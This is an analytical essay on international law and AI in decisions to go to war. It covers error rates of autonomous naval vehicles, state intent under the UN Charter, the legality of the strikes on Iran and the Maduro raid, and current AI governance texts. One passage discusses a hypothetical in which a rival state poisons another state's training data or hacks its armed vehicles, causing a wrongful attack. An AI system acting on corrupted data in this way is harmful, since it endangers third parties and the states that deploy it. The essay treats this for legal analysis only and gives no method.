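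None of these standards says how accurate a system must be. Suppose A's vehicles judge each passing ship correctly 99.9% of the time and meet 1,000 ships a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It falls to about 1% at 99.999% accuracy. A test on a few hundred ships could not distinguish these two systems, so a state that promised "very high confidence" would need far more testing.

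In the poisoning scenario, A's responsibility depends on when B interfered. If B corrupted the data before A finished testing, A is probably responsible, because a reasonable state would have protected its data and noticed the effects. If B hacked the vehicles later, despite reasonable security, A might have acted reasonably. It might also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the law. Others would reply that any state with armed autonomous vehicles should expect someone to hack them. Deeks similarly argues that both states whose fleets fought each other underwater probably acted unreasonably, because such encounters are now easy to foresee.

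B's responsibility depends on what it could foresee. If it could tell that the vehicles might launch missiles, there is a strong argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise it probably broke only the weaker rule against intervening in A's affairs.

C has to decide whether to retaliate long before any lawyer settles the legal question. Deeks thinks A would have to contact C at once, and perhaps open the vehicles' records to show that the attack was a mistake. A navy might be very reluctant to reveal how its weapons work, but a state without usable records would have little to offer except its word. In Erskine's policy report, Deeks therefore recommends open reviews after any error and contracts that let defence ministries see how suppliers trained their systems. She also wants allies to state publicly which standard of care they accept. If rivals did the same, a victim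 would know what to expect and might be less likely to retaliate.

### Does the state's intention matter?

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can break the ban on force without intending to and without being careless. But most writers on the subject think Article 2(4) requires intention, and those who discuss it in detail usually require hostile intent towards the state attacked. On that view, A did not break the ban when its poisoned vehicles hit C's ship.

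Buchan relies partly on the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the pilots had an outdated map. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Buchan also points out that recent government statements on cyber operations do not require intention, and that Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state intended or should reasonably have expected.

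This evidence is suggestive at best. Buchan admits that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking Article 2(4), and a government that doesn't mention intention has not necessarily rejected it as a requirement. The practical argument against requiring intention is stronger. A state's intention is hard to prove even when people made the decision, and requiring it could leave a village without the Charter's protection because the drone that hit it had malfunctioned.

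Buchan writes that the air-defence system on the *Vincennes* misidentified the airliner, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the system was right and the crew overruled it. Which account is correct could decide the case under objective reasonableness, but it would not matter under Buchan's rule, because the United States caused the deaths either way. The United States eventually paid compensation for the airliner and the embassy without admitting legal liability.

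Buchan holds a state responsible only for effects that its conduct caused, and part of Buchan's test for causation is whether the state should have expected the effect. In the poisoning scenario, both Deeks and Buchan would therefore ask what A could have foreseen. They differ most clearly when a state is careful and its system fails anyway, because Deeks might excuse the state and Buchan would not.

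A state's responsibility usually means an apology, compensation or a promise to change, and no court can impose these on a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Individual leaders can commit the crime of aggression, but only if the act manifestly violates the UN Charter, and an honest mistake about an incoming attack rarely would. The International Criminal Court also cannot try nationals of non-member states, including the United States, Israel and Iran, for that crime.

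### When may a state attack a foreign leader?

A state that kills a foreign leader in peacetime uses force against that leader's country, so it needs a right of self-defence, however dangerous the leader is. Once an armed conflict exists, international humanitarian law also applies. It permits attacks on members of the armed forces but protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

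Many national leaders are hard to classify because they hold both political and military power. Israel's military defended the killing of Khamenei by saying that he was commander-in-chief and made the final decisions on Iran's military operations, The Jewish Chronicle reports. Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, two international lawyers writing for Just Security, also considered him a lawful target. A Lawfare article reaches the opposite conclusion. Under the American doctrine it describes, a political leader is a lawful target only if the political role is incidental to the leader's real function as a military commander. In the article's analysis, Muammar Gaddafi met this test but Khamenei did not.

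That distinction is hard to apply, since Gaddafi also ruled Libya for four decades. A better test is whether the leader directs military operations. Under that test, a monarch who is commander-in-chief in name only would be protected, while Khamenei probably would not be. An attacker would still have to consider the civilians nearby.

Khamenei died in the first strikes, which raises the question of whether he was already a lawful target, according to *Legality of Khamenei's Killing Is a Murky Area*, Financial Radars' summary of a legal analysis. Even if he was, the war could still be illegal, because the law on when states may use force operates independently of the law on how they fight, as a Verfassungsblog (2026) article stresses. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier on the first morning of an illegal invasion may commit no war crime, but the invading state has still broken the UN Charter.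 The same could be true of a missile strike on a supreme leader.

Attacks meant to topple a government may also be disproportionate. Roscini notes doubts that regime change could ever be proportionate self-defence, though one scholar would allow it in very rare cases where nothing else could stop the attack on the defending state.

According to Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026), international law has no general rule against killing state leaders, although particular rules may protect them. One of these, head-of-state immunity, shields a serving leader from arrest and trial by another country's courts, but it does not protect a commander from lawful attack in war.

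The United States has its own ban. A presidential order forbids anyone working for the government to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination", but does not define the word. American governments have long held that killing an enemy commander in a lawful war or in self-defence is not assassination. A president can also override the ban at any time, as Washington Monthly's *Amid War in Mideast, Lingering Questions Over Killing Iran's Leader* (2026) explains. The ban can therefore make officials ask for legal advice, but it cannot stop a determined president. Amos Guiora, a former Israeli military legal adviser, thinks the killing of Khamenei was closer to assassination than to a targeted killing, in Washington Examiner's *How does US-Israeli strategy of decapitation fit into international law?*

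### The legal case for the war on Iran

*The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel and the United States both claimed self-defence under Article 51. Iran called the attack aggression and claimed self-defence for its own response, according to *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* (L'Orient Today).

The American ambassador set out his government's case ten days after the war began, in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He said the United States was defending itself and Israel, and cited decades of attacks by Iran and its allies, as well as Iran's missile production and nuclear programme. He also said peaceful measures had been exhausted, which is hard to reconcile with the round of negotiations due the week after the strike.

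In April the State Department's legal adviser gave a fuller argument, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Attacks by Iran and its allies had led to an armed conflict with Israel and the United States by June 2025 at the latest.
2. The ceasefire that month only paused the conflict, because all sides kept preparing to fight.
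3. A state in a continuing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

The statement adds that the war would pass the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway, but it expressly does not rely on imminence. Israel had relied on imminence in June 2025, when it told the United Nations that it was acting against imminent Iranian attacks and in the "last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian nuclear weapon.

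The third step is the weakest. The legal adviser supports it by quoting a predecessor's 2016 speech, but the passage was about fighting armed groups, and the statement simply extends it to states. The argument would also let any state attack another years after they exchanged fire, if they had never made peace. Iran could have used it to justify a surprise attack on Israel in January. The Jerusalem Post reports that many legal experts consider the war unjustified under the Charter. A critique in Just Security calls the American argument defective and warns that it could further erode limits on the use of force.

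The dispute also affects how to describe AI's role. Software that helped to find Khamenei was a targeting tool in an existing war if the American theory is right, but helped two states to start a new war if it is wrong. Neither the letter nor the April statement mentions AI, and Article 51 did not require the United States to say whether it had used any.

### The legal case for seizing Maduro

The United States treated the capture of Venezuela's president as a law-enforcement matter and took him to face drug charges. But a criminal charge is not one of the exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force, so it cannot justify bombing another country's capital. Drug trafficking is also not normally an armed attack, which is what the Charter requires for self-defence. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* lists the raid, along with the strikes on Iran, among several recent challenges to orthodox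 views of the law on force.

Maduro's trial also raises the question of whether he has immunity as a head of state. The United States had not recognised him as Venezuela's legitimate president for years. American courts rejected a claim to head-of-state immunity by Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom US forces captured after invading in 1989, partly because the United States had never recognised him as head of state. This reasoning lets the state making the arrest remove a leader's immunity in its own courts by refusing to recognise the leader. Even if an American court can lawfully try Maduro, that would not make the raid lawful.

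### What do international rules say about AI and war?

Governments have discussed military AI mainly as a problem of weapons. A UN expert group has worked on lethal autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on them in 2023. That February the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). An American-led political declaration followed, and 51 countries had signed it by November. Erskine and Miller criticise the declaration for discussing military AI as weapons and for referring states to international humanitarian law, not to the law on starting wars.

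The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went further with its Blueprint for Action, which covers intelligence and command as well as weapons. The Blueprint warns that AI could cause miscalculation and escalation and lower the threshold for conflict, and it lists the UN Charter as part of the relevant law. Sixty-one states supported it, but it is not legally binding.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The resolution also stresses the need for safeguards relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Erskine's team submitted its policy report, which raised the issue of decisions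 to start wars directly with the UN. The secretary-general published a summary of the views and proposals in June 2025.

Lawyers have begun to work out the details. International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a collection from the US Naval War College, includes articles on the ban on the use of force, what counts as an armed attack, and necessity and proportionality. Most of the other articles are about criminal trials or how states fight.

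Nuclear weapons are the one area where governments have made specific promises about AI and the decision to use force. American nuclear guidance from 2024 goes further than the joint pledges of 2022 and 2024 by committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The Blueprint uses nearly the same words.

"Informing" could cover many things, including using an AI system to tell the president whether missiles are on their way. But a human in the loop might only forward the system's warning. The pledges do not specify how much that person must understand or how much time they must have to check the warning, and other states cannot inspect the arrangement.

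### Is there a regulatory blind spot?

Erskine and Miller argue that governments have largely overlooked AI in decisions to start wars. They suggest several reasons. Software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon and often has civilian uses. Governments discuss war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they do so. Some also find the danger too speculative to regulate.

The claim is too strong if it means that the law does not cover these decisions. The Charter applies to every use of force, whether the government relied on a spy, a satellite or a language model. Resolution 79/239 states this expressly for military AI, and the Blueprint mentions Erskine and Miller's main concerns. They acknowledge this progress and say that the articles in their collection helped prompt it, but they offer little evidence for this.

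Few legal rules cover the use of AI to advise on going to war. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but a program that only estimates the chance of invasion is hard to call a weapon. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that join it but does not cover national defence. None of the texts discussed here requires a government to test software before using it to advise on war, to keep a record of the advice or to tell anyone afterwards that it used AI. Only the nuclear pledges specify any decision that a person must make.

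States could close part of this gap without a new treaty. They already have to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and a group of them could promise to say in those reports whether an AI assessment had contributed to their claim of an armed attack. They would have to confirm that a person had checked the assessment and that the records still existed, but would not have to reveal the intelligence. The states most likely to start wars might refuse, and those that agreed could leave things out. Even so, officials who knew they would have to sign such a statement would have a reason to ask, before the war began, how the software reached its answer.
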